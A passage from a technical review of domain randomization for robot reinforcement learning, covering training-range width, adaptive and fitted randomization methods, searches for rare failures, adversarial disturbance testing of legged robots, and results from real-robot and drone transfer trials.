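Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, varied the width of P. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it) on 18 simulated control tasks, both without randomization and at four widths. In the randomized runs, they multiplied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and link length by uniformly sampled factors.

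They tested the policies in two fixed sets of 15 simulators. In the central set, every factor was close to its nominal value. In the shifted set, every factor was further from its nominal value, in ranges that excluded the centre. If each property has a single factor, the published ranges imply the following shares of training draws.

| Training width | Mass factor | All five factors in the central test ranges | All five in the shifted test ranges |
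|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Randomization could help all three algorithms, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage. For example, it improved SAC substantially on two walking-robot tasks. But wider training ranges did not reliably give better results. In the central tests, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, and widening it further could reduce the gain. In the shifted tests, the broad and extensive training ranges contained every test simulator, yet policies trained on them did not consistently beat those trained on narrower ranges. On a task where a finger spins an object, narrow training did well with all three algorithms, even though every shifted test lay outside its range.

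Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide ranges make learning harder and spread experience thinly. Extensive training covers all the shifted tests, but only about one draw in 500 resembles them, as the shares in the table show. These shares overstate the problem, however, because a policy can also learn from simulators that differ from the test in one or two factors.

The transfer tests used only the best training run for each setting, so they don't show whether wide ranges make training less reliable. That matters to an engineer who can do only one or two runs. The tests also used the same physics engine as training.

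### Ranges too wide to learn

A wide training range can rule out a good policy if the policy has no chance to correct its errors. In *BayesSim* (2019), a simulated arm moved an object across a table, with friction drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1. Training on the whole range worked very well when the arm could keep pushing and correct its errors, but gave very poor results when it usually had only one chance to slide the object to the target. The right push depends on the friction, so a policy that isn't given the friction has to use a compromise.

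In other cases, a good policy probably exists but training does not find it. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while the cabinet's sideways position varied. After 200 training iterations, the arm had learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 centimetres, but only to reach the handle when it was 10 centimetres. The policy received the handle's position as an input, so it did not have to guess where the cabinet was. A larger network or longer training might have been enough to handle the wider variation.

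Randomizing many parameters at once can prevent a policy from learning anything useful. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, trained an arm to push a box with a hidden, off-centre weight. They varied 17 parameters, mostly friction and damping in the arm's joints. Ten policies trained on values sampled uniformly from the full ranges succeeded in 0.02 per cent of simulated episodes, compared with 15 per cent for policies trained in a single simulator.

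Widening the range gradually can avoid this problem. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a simulated hand to turn a block to requested orientations. They compared runs at four fixed widths with a run that started from one simulator and widened P as it learned. With a fixed range, training from scratch took longer as the range got wider, and the gradual run learned much faster than all four. Tiboni and colleagues also found that gradual widening beat fixed training, even when both ended with the same uniform distribution. Poor results from training on a fixed wide range are therefore weak evidence that no policy can handle that range.

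### Sampling simulators where the policy behaves differently

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keep the parameter range fixed and learn where in it to sample. A group of 10 or 15 small learners proposes parameter values, and the policy runs in each proposed simulator and in a reference simulator with default values. A classifier predicts from the recorded motion which simulator produced it. The learners get more reward when the classifier recognizes the altered simulator, which pushes them toward parameters that make the policy behave differently. As the policy learns to cope with those parameters, its behaviour becomes closer to its behaviour in the reference simulator, and the learners move to other parameters.

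"Active Domain Randomization" compares ways of sampling engine strength in Lunar Lander, over a range of 8 to 20 with a default of 13. Policies trained with uniform sampling failed with weak engines, although a quarter of the draws lay between 8 and 11. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well over the whole range. The paper's active sampling method did nearly as well without being given the hard range in advance.

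In tests on two real robot arms, with 125 attempts per method in each setting, active sampling did at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

The policy still maximizes an average return, but over a distribution that shifts towards simulators where its behaviour is unusual. Mehta and colleagues do not reweight the episodes to correct for this shift, so the method maximizes neither the average over the original range nor a CVaR. Unusual behaviour also need not mean a low return, since a robot may need a different gait on slippery ground.

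Like worst-case training, the method can get stuck on simulators where the task is impossible. When the range of engine strengths started at 6, the learners concentrated on strengths at which the lander always hit the ground too fast, and the resulting policies were useless. Mehta and colleagues raised the lower limit after seeing this sampling pattern. They see a benefit in being able to spot a badly chosen range this way before anyone tries the policy on a robot.

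### Widening the range while performance holds

Automatic domain randomization, the gradual method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, samples each parameter uniformly from a range that starts as a single calibrated value. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to one end of its range, samples the others from their ranges, and runs the policy. After enough tests at that end, it moves the end outward if average performance is above an upper threshold and inward if it is below a lower one.

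The policy therefore maximizes average return over a uniform distribution whose width depends on average performance at its edges. This can leave rare failures inside the range. Suppose a policy fails only when each of four parameters is in the worst tenth of its range. When the algorithm tests the bad end of one parameter, the other three are all in their worst tenths in only one test out of 1,000. These failures barely lower the average, so the range keeps growing.

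After about 14 days of training, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges turned the simulated block to an average of 42.5 orientations in a row, out of a maximum of 50. A policy trained with automatic ranges for about as long averaged 40.5. The test distribution was very similar to the hand-chosen one, on which the automatic policy had never trained directly. The automatic policy did better on the real hand, so the other policy's small advantage in simulation did not predict transfer.

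DORAEMON, the method of Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, also widens P as the policy improves, but treats this as an explicit optimization problem:

maximize the entropy of P, subject to: probability of success under P ≥ g.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For independent uniform parameters, it is the sum of the logarithms of their widths, so doubling any one width adds log 2. The engineer defines success, for example as a return above some threshold, and sets the target success rate g. DORAEMON gives each parameter a Beta distribution, which can be peaked or flat over a bounded range, and limits the KL divergence between successive versions of P.

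It needs no extra simulations to evaluate a candidate distribution P′. If K past episodes used parameters drawn from P, the estimated success rate under P′ is

(1/K) Σ [ P′(ξ)/P(ξ) ] × (1 for a success, 0 for a failure).

If the success rate falls below g, the algorithm first looks for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate, because some parameter values may make the task impossible.

All experiments used g = 0.5. Tiboni and colleagues note that this keeps the median return acceptable, and that catastrophic returns in simulators where success is impossible do not affect the median. But like a violation probability, the constraint does not measure how bad failures are in simulators where success is possible. The policy update still maximizes average return, so the severity of failures can affect what the policy learns but not how far P widens.

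On six simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method, DORAEMON generally reached a higher success rate over the full range than the alternatives, or learned faster. On two of the tasks, performance later declined, probably because P had come to include simulators in which the task was harder or impossible. The table gives the results for the box-pushing arm. LSDR, from *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), also learns P without data from the real robot. In this comparison, its objective is good average performance over a reference range.

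| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot (30 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Fixed, full range | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% |

On the real robot, DORAEMON did clearly better than the fixed range and the single simulator. Its lead over LSDR was only four successes in 30 attempts, about one standard error.

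### Fitting the distribution to a machine

The methods so far need no data from the target machine. SimOpt, by Chebotar and colleagues, uses a few real episodes to bring P closer to that machine's dynamics. It trains a policy on P, then runs it on the robot and in many simulators. It then adjusts a Gaussian P to reduce the average difference between the real and simulated trajectories, while limiting how far P can move, and repeats the cycle. EPOpt can also refit P, but Chebotar and colleagues point out that SimOpt's policy maximizes the average return and is therefore risk-neutral.

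In simulation, SimOpt learned to open a drawer 15 centimetres from its expected position after three cycles, and one 22 centimetres away after five. The hardware tests used three robot runs per cycle. After two cycles, a real arm swung a peg on a soft rope into a hole in 18 of 20 attempts. After one cycle, another arm opened a real drawer in all 20 attempts.

Fitting by the average squared difference tends to remove the spread that makes P useful for robustness. If o(ξ) is a simulated measurement and o* the real one, then

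E[ (o(ξ) − o*)² ] = (mean of o(ξ) − o*)² + variance of o(ξ).

Varying the parameters adds variance, so the best fit usually comes from a P concentrated at a single point. SimOpt's limit on each change to P and its small number of cycles slow this narrowing, but the fitting objective does not reward spread.

*BayesSim* instead estimates a posterior over the parameters. It trains a network on simulated episodes to predict a mixture of Gaussians for ξ from summary statistics of the motion, and applies the network to data from the target. For a pole balanced on a cart, the posterior gives probability to both a short, heavy pole and a long, light one if they fit the motion equally well. The policy is trained to maximize average return under this posterior. In the one-shot sliding task, it got higher rewards near the true friction than a policy trained on the whole range. As in EPOpt's test of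 refitting P, the target was a simulator from the family.

*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) fits P to recorded robot motion by maximum likelihood, the kind of fit that Fickinger and colleagues analyse. The motion can come from a person guiding the robot. To estimate the likelihood, DROPO sets the simulator to each recorded state, repeats the recorded actions under many draws of ξ, and fits a Gaussian to the resulting next states. It then trains the policy to maximize average return under the fitted P.

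For one measurement, let v be the variance that P produces, ε an allowance for noise, and e² the mean squared error of the average prediction. Up to constants, DROPO minimizes

log(v + ε) + e²/(v + ε),

so the best v is e² − ε, or zero if ε is larger than e². The fitted distribution therefore has spread only if the average prediction misses the data by more than the noise allowance. Setting ε too high turns the method into ordinary system identification, and setting it too low makes P unnecessarily wide. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki raise ε until the error stops falling noticeably. This choice affects how robust the policy is, although it looks like a setting for sensor noise.

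### A benchmark of fitting methods

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compares DROPO and SimOpt with DROID and BayRn. DROID fits P by minimizing the difference between recorded and replayed motion. BayRn instead searches for the P whose trained policy earns the highest return on the target.

The targets were simulated versions of the hopper, half-cheetah, walker and humanoid. In one set of tests, some value of ξ matched the target exactly. In another, the recorded data were noisy. In a third, some of the training simulator's parameters were fixed at values 20 per cent too low. Each method received at most five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds of motion in total. The reported returns are averages over three runs.

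DROPO had the highest average return and solved every task in the first two sets from a single recording. SimOpt solved most tasks within five recordings, but a bad intermediate policy could spoil its later data, as happened on the humanoid. BayRn did best on the hopper with wrong fixed parameters, where it could optimize the target return without having to explain the motion. It did worse on robots with more parameters.

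The spread of DROID's simulator parameters shrank almost to zero, so its policies in effect trained in a single simulator. This only partly explains its poor results. DROID also replays a whole recording without resetting the simulator, so small errors accumulate and a simulated walker can fall where the real one didn't. DROPO resets the simulator along the way, but this requires knowing the target's full state. DROPO also took more computation than DROID and needed several runs to choose ε.

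### Whether better identification removes the need for randomization

Training on masses that a robot doesn't have seems wasteful if an engineer can measure the robot accurately. The fitting experiments support this when the simulator can reproduce the robot. From 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated hopper, DROPO and DROID both recovered all four body masses to three decimal places. All of the benchmark's methods also transferred successfully to the hopper when some value of ξ matched it exactly.

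An experiment on a real puck-sliding task supports the same conclusion. A robot arm had to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target, and policies trained with DROPO and DROID both beat policies trained on randomly chosen uniform ranges. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki attribute the lack of a difference between DROPO and DROID to the task, because the policy receives no feedback after the shot and cannot correct its errors. But DROPO's fitted standard deviations were also at most 0.4 per cent of the corresponding means, so the two methods' training distributions hardly differed in width. The experiment supports accurate identification for a one-shot task, but it does not show whether a wider distribution would have helped.

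The strongest evidence against relying on identification alone comes from a hopper experiment by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki. They set the simulator's torso mass 1 kilogram too low and let the methods change only the other three masses, so no choice of those masses could reproduce the recorded motion.

| Body part | True mass | DROPO: mean and standard deviation | DROID: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso (fixed in the simulator) | 3.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
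| Second mass | 3.93 | 4.71 ± 0.67 | 4.02 |
| Third mass | 2.71 | 3.18 ± 0.21 | 3.59 |
| Fourth mass | 5.09 | 4.39 ± 0.83 | 4.85 |

Policies trained on DROPO's distribution almost matched one trained directly on the target, while those trained on DROID's did much worse. This suggests that spread in the adjustable parameters can partly compensate for an error elsewhere. But the experiment used only three training runs per method, and the two fitted distributions differ in their means as well as their spreads. Training a policy at DROPO's means without any spread would show how much the spread contributes.

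A wider training distribution did not always produce better policies on this hopper. *BayesSim*'s standard deviations were between a third and a half of its means, compared with 6 to 19 per cent for DROPO, and its policies hopped more slowly than DROPO's. Some policies trained on arbitrary uniform ranges did well, so manual trial and error might also have found a suitable distribution P.

Better identification therefore justifies a narrower range for a parameter that the engineer can measure and that stays constant. It gives less reason to narrow P if the simulator omits part of the physics, or if the robot later wears or picks up a load. An engineer can estimate a mass from recorded motion, but the same recording may not show changes after deployment. The guarantees that Fickinger and colleagues prove for offline fitting do not determine how much spread to keep in P for missing physics or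 later changes.

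## Searches for rare catastrophic failures

A simulator accepts any parameters, so a search for rare failures can use earlier results to choose which parameters to try next, instead of relying on random draws from P. Researchers use such searches to train policies, test finished ones, and estimate how often policies fail.

### Choosing a policy and a simulator in turn

ALOQ, the method that Paul and colleagues proposed in 2016 for significant rare events, keeps the average-case objective and changes only how the learner estimates the average. It fits a Gaussian process to all the episodes run so far. This statistical model predicts the return for any pair of policy and simulator parameters, and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. Averaging the predictions over P gives an estimate of a policy's mean return without further simulation. Each round has four steps:

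1. Choose the policy with the highest estimated mean return plus κ times the standard deviation of that estimate. A policy can qualify because it looks good or because the model knows little about it.
2. For this policy, choose the ξ whose simulation would most reduce the uncertainty about its mean return.
3. Run the policy in that simulator and update the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the policy that now has the highest estimated mean.

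Step 2 spreads the runs over the range of ξ rather than looking specifically for failures. Random draws would keep repeating the common values. ALOQ also stretches the parts of the range where the return changes abruptly, since a difference of a few centimetres can cause a collision and turn a good return into a terrible one.

The first tests used a simulated three-joint arm that had to bring its tip as close as possible to a target. In one task, the robot may have misjudged its position, and a posture that puts the tip exactly on the target has a 12 per cent chance of hitting a wall. In the other, the first joint has a 5 per cent chance of breaking at some angles. Both accidents incur a large cost. The table gives the median expected cost of the final posture over 20 runs.

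| Method | Wall task | Joint task |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with ξ drawn at random in step 2 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Same kind of search over policies, ignoring ξ | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| TRPO | 28.3 | 148.0 |

With random draws in step 2, a quarter of the runs on the joint task ended at a cost above 100. TRPO solved both tasks when Paul and colleagues removed the accidents. With the accidents, it quickly settled on a poor posture and was still stuck there after 10,000 simulated episodes. But TRPO updated its policy after every five episodes, and an accident with a 5 per cent chance of occurring in each episode would be absent from 77 per cent of those batches. Larger batches might have helped, so the comparison may understate how well random sampling can perform.

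All these methods optimize the same average. The safe posture scores best on that average, so TRPO's broken joints show that the learner estimated or optimized the average poorly, and are not evidence against the average-case objective. As with policies A and B earlier, a better estimate helps only if the loss from an accident is large enough to noticeably affect the average.

A third arm task compared ALOQ with certainty equivalence. Excessive torque could break a joint, and the safe limit depended on an unknown property of the joints that the learner had to estimate from a few noisy trials. ALOQ maximized average performance over the resulting posterior, while certainty equivalence used only the most probable value. ALOQ's policy had an average cost of 19.8, compared with 28.8 for certainty equivalence, and 0.2 per cent of its episodes had a very high cost, compared with 4.2 per cent. However,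 it had slightly fewer very low-cost episodes, 61 per cent compared with 67.

The last test used a six-legged robot that had to cross a finish line within five seconds. Each of its two front and two back legs could be shortened, with probability 10 per cent, or missing, with probability 5 per cent. The 81 possible configurations range in probability from 52 per cent for an intact robot to six in a million for one missing all four of these legs. In simulation, ALOQ found a gait with a much higher expected reward than the version with random draws. Paul and colleagues then ran a gait on the real robot, after changing the problem so that only the rear legs could be damaged. They say it performed well but give no scores, so the hardware test adds little to the simulated results.

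### Choosing training conditions for a neural network

ALOQ's statistical model takes the policy's parameters as inputs, which works for three joint angles but not for a network with 20,000 weights. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) trains the network with TRPO and uses the search only to choose the distribution from which the next batch of simulators comes. A Gaussian process predicts how good the policy will be after the update, given that distribution and a "fingerprint" of the current policy. The fingerprint consists of the training iteration and a Gaussian fitted to the states the policy visits or the actions it takes.

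TRPO thus trains on a distribution other than the original P, and the method does not correct its gradients for the difference. But after each update, it measures the policy's average return under P by running the policy across the values of ξ and weighting each return by the probability of its ξ under P. The search uses these measurements to identify which training distributions improve that average.

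Each of the three test tasks had one important rare condition. In the first, the agent earned more the closer it walked to a cliff edge whose position was uncertain, and lost 5,000 if it fell. In the second, the half-cheetah had to run at a speed of 2, except that in 2 per cent of episodes a speed of 4 earned a large bonus. In the third, a four-legged "ant" had a 5 per cent chance of damage when it went faster than 2. The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the average return.

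| How TRPO got its simulators | Cliff | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint method | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| New random distribution at each update | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every simulator, weighted by its probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| Draws from P | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |

For the half-cheetah, EPOpt trained on the best episodes instead of the worst, because the rare event in that task is a bonus. EPOpt optimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR) rather than average return, so a low average does not by itself mean that it failed at its objective.

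In the third row, every update included the rare condition at exactly its true weight, yet the policy still did much worse than with the fingerprint method. Missing the rare event therefore apparently does not fully explain why random sampling does poorly. A policy may need a lot of practice in a rare condition, beyond just seeing it, before it can discover a better way to behave.

On the ant, the search raised the probability of damage during training from 5 per cent to about 50. Training with a fixed probability between 30 and 70 per cent eventually worked equally well, though it was slower at first. An engineer who already knows which condition is dangerous could therefore get most of the benefit by oversampling it by hand. The method also requires evaluating each policy over the whole range of ξ, which is practical only for a few parameters.

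### Predicting failures from weaker versions of a policy

A search for failures of a finished policy needs some failures to learn from, but a good policy rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use failures from earlier in training, when the same agent failed more often. They train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final policy, they draw 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions from P, run the policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until it fails.

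The experiments used a car in a racing simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track, and a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing from a given pose. The figures are medians over five agents.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in computing time was smaller, because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average, compared with 70 minutes to train the predictor and 6 minutes to search.

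The humanoid had trained for about 275,000 episodes. Testing it on 300,000 random episodes would still have left about a 6.5 per cent chance of finding no failures. Replaying the starting poses that had led to falls in training took fewer episodes, typically about 10,000, but one agent had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others.

At least one policy could cope with each of these failure cases, because Uesato and colleagues took the starting poses from episodes in which another trained agent stayed upright. The searches varied starting conditions rather than masses or friction, but the same procedure would work for any ξ that the engineer can set. It is useful only where failures are rare. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, found 6,668 failures in 10,000 uniform draws for a scripted robot arm, so finding them required no predictor.

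### From a search to a failure probability

A search that runs mostly dangerous cases will find many failures, so its raw failure rate is not a valid estimate of the rate under P. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure at ξ by P(ξ)/Q(ξ), where Q is the distribution the search draws from. CeSoR uses the same kind of weights.

Take policy A from the earlier example, which always fails in a regime of probability 0.001. Suppose the search draws from that regime half the time. Each failure then counts 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 50 failures in 100 runs, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, which is correct, and its typical error is 10 per cent. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of direct draws needed for a relative error r as

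N = (1 − q)/(q r²).

With r = 0.1, this is about 100,000 draws when the failure probability q is 0.001, and 10¹¹ when it is one in a billion.

In practice nobody knows the failure region in advance, so Uesato and colleagues use their predictor f instead. They show that the best Q is proportional to P times the square root of the true failure probability. If the robot falls 4 per cent of the time from one start and 1 per cent from another, the first start's probability should be raised by twice as large a factor as the second's. They needed 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence. For driving, they needed 750 with the predictor and 11,000 without it.

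Better estimates also help an engineer choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the predictor, they identified the weak versions and chose one that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The latest version was not the safest, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

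The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the policy fails in a new way that the predictor gives a very low probability, the search will seldom sample that failure, and most estimates will be too low. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* describes the same problem for importance sampling in general when a system can fail in several distinct ways.

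*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates how often four simulated systems fail when random disturbances act at every time step. Its method trains a network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current state. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, uses one distribution for all states. The table gives the average absolute error relative to the reference probability, with 50,000 episodes per estimate.

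| System | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car near a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, and underestimated the failure probability by about half. Its results varied little between trials, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error. The new method's error on this task was 6 per cent, which is about as small as the test can detect. The reference value comes from roughly 200 failures in ten million direct runs, so it is uncertain by about 7 per cent.

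A precise estimate still depends on P. Suppose a pendulum falls only in gusts of at least four standard deviations. If real gusts have a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than the simulated ones, gusts strong enough to make it fall are more than four times as common as in the simulation. Rare failures lie in the tails of the distribution, where engineers usually have the least data, so an error in P can easily be larger than the error that a better search removes.

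### Learned attacks on a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for any sequence of small disturbances that would topple a four-legged robot, regardless of its probability. They trained an adversary network, as in RARL, but kept the policy under attack fixed. They rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, with smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. When they instead rewarded the adversary for lowering the policy's return, as RARL does, the robot walked badly but did not fall.

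The first target was a simple policy trained without random pushes. Four standard tests, with constant, changing or sudden pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, never made the simulated robot fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same limit, made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot by joystick, and only three succeeded.

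They then trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood larger attacks than a policy trained without pushes, but an adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall. The training forces therefore covered the adversary's range, but the random sequences apparently did not prepare the policy for dangerous sequences. Suppose, for example, that a fall requires seven successive pushes, each within the right quarter of all directions. Seven random pushes would meet this condition on average once in 16,384 attempts.

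The most demanding target was a walking policy that had been used on underground courses in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could change the velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single kind of attack succeeded within these limits, but any two together did. An attack on commands and orientation also toppled the real robot on flat ground. When the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees, this attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

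Shi and colleagues chose the limits to keep the attacks realistic, and penalized adversaries whose output jumped between extremes. They measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. Their conclusion that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible" goes further than the evidence. The measurements show that errors of this size occur, but not that they would coincide with harmful commands at the right moments, as they do when an adversary reacts to the robot's every movement. The experiment also gives no failure rate, because it does not assign a probability to each sequence.

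### Retraining on the failures found

Finding a weakness is useful even without a failure rate, because an engineer can train against it. Shi and colleagues continued to train the competition policy, replacing random disturbances with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the adversary. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the policy also withstood the attacks on the real robot. Its average error in following commands rose only slightly, by at most 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains.

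Retraining a policy once may only replace one weakness with another. When the first adversary could push the simple robot from only one side, the retrained policy resisted those pushes but failed against a new adversary that pushed from the other side. Each run of the search also tends to converge on one strategy, and Shi and colleagues have no guarantee that repeated runs will find every weakness.

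*Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots with attacks applied only in states where the policy is vulnerable. With the same types and limits of disturbance, the resulting policies were more robust than those trained with domain randomization. According to the paper, this is because attacks on a stable robot achieve little and make the policy too cautious.

Starting from failures that really happened avoids some of the doubt about plausibility. *F4R* (2026) rebuilds a robot's recorded failures in simulation, varies the relevant conditions around each one, and rejects variations that make the task impossible. Every accepted failure gets equal weight in training, however often it occurs and however much damage it does, so the policy no longer maximizes an average over the conditions of use. An engineer may want a rare failure to count as much as a common one if the rare one destroys the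 robot.

Failure search can also alternate with a statistical test. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a neural network to raise its lowest return over a finite list of scenarios while respecting safety limits. Each scenario combines a starting state with a sequence of disturbances. They then test the network on new random scenarios, add any failure to the list, and train again. When a test finds no failure, it bounds the probability of a violation, and they move on to a larger region of starting states.

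The final regions were 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a pole balanced on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, the difference between the two tasks comes mostly from the number of state variables. With the usual four for the cart and twelve for the quadrotor, both regions would be about 57 per cent wider in each direction than the certified ones.

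Because the tests use random draws, they will usually miss failures much rarer than the bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this by combining importance sampling with a search for critical regions that the nominal distribution seldom reaches. Such a method can greatly reduce the computation needed to test for a given failure probability.

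## Transfer trials on real robots and machines

A search inside a simulator can't reveal failures caused by physics the simulator omits. Early hardware trials, such as Peng and colleagues' with the puck-pushing arm, mainly showed that policies trained on randomized dynamics could work on a real robot at all. OpenAI then trained a robot hand to turn objects, randomizing both dynamics and camera images. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how OpenAI later extended this work to a Rubik's Cube with automatic domain randomization. More recent trials vary the amount of randomization or the training objective and measure the effect on the machine's performance.

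### Walking without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) tested whether a walking robot needs dynamics randomization. They trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot in a single simulator to maximize the expected reward for following a reference gait. The policies trotted and paced on the real robot without further training, although earlier work on the same robot had needed an extra adaptation step.

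They then increased one disturbance at a time and recorded the largest at which the robot stayed up for more than ten seconds.

| Disturbance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Control delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

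The simulator predicted the tolerance to delay well but overestimated the steepest climb by a factor of about three. The simulated figures are averages over three policies per gait, but only one per gait ran on the robot because Xie and colleagues were worried about damaging it.

Giving the policy an estimate of the body's velocity and using lower motor stiffness mattered more than randomization. Pacing policies without the velocity estimate often fell sideways on the real robot, and trotting policies failed when the motor controllers were four times as stiff. Randomizing mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay did not prevent these failures. In simulation, it reduced the extra mass the policies could carry from 18 kilograms to 8 or 9, although mass was one of the randomized parameters.

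Randomization also reduced the top speed of the trotting policy that did transfer, from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds, again in both. But the robot's actual delay was typically under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance.

Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only parameters with significant modelling errors. Their evidence comes from moderate gaits on a robot whose body mass the manufacturer had measured to within about 5 per cent. They expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. They compared average-case training with training in a single simulator, and did not test worst-case or CVaR training.

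### The speed lost to wide ranges

Racing makes the performance lost to randomization easy to measure. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly small drones through seven gates on a figure-eight track. Training maximized the average return, which rewarded progress towards the next gate and penalized collisions. They fitted a model to each of two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, and randomly varied its parameters by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent, or not at all. They also trained a "general" policy on parameter ranges meant to cover both drones.

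Each policy made three 12-second flights on each drone it was meant for. The table gives averages over those flights.

| Training | 3-inch: gates | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates | 5-inch: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 per cent | 38.7 | 7.1 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20 per cent | 35.3 | 6.5 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| 30 per cent | 37.0 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
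| General | 31.0 | 6.4 | 46.0 | 7.8 |

In simulated copies of these flights, the policies trained without randomization passed 46 gates with the smaller drone and about 59 with the larger, at least as many as any other policy. On the real drones, the same policies soon began to miss gates. A little randomization was therefore essential here, but raising it from 10 to 30 per cent reduced the average speed by 10 per cent on the smaller drone and 19 per cent on the larger.

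Performance does not fall steadily as the ranges widen, however. On the larger drone, the 20 per cent policy passed the most gates, and the general policy flew faster than the 30 per cent one despite its mostly wider ranges. Ferede and colleagues appear to have flown only one trained policy per setting, so differences between training runs could explain these reversals. Repeat flights of the same randomized policy differed by at most one gate, but this shows only that each policy flew consistently.

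Some of the lost speed may come from the difficulty of learning over a wide range of parameters. In simulation, the network did not clearly improve when given past states or actions, or even the true parameters. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might change this result.

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, found a similar trade-off with a model race car. They also maximized the average return. They tested each setting over 20 laps, but do not say explicitly whether the real car drove them. As they randomized tyre friction more widely, laps became slower but the car strayed less from the track. Randomizing all the vehicle's parameters produced slower laps and more straying than randomizing friction alone.

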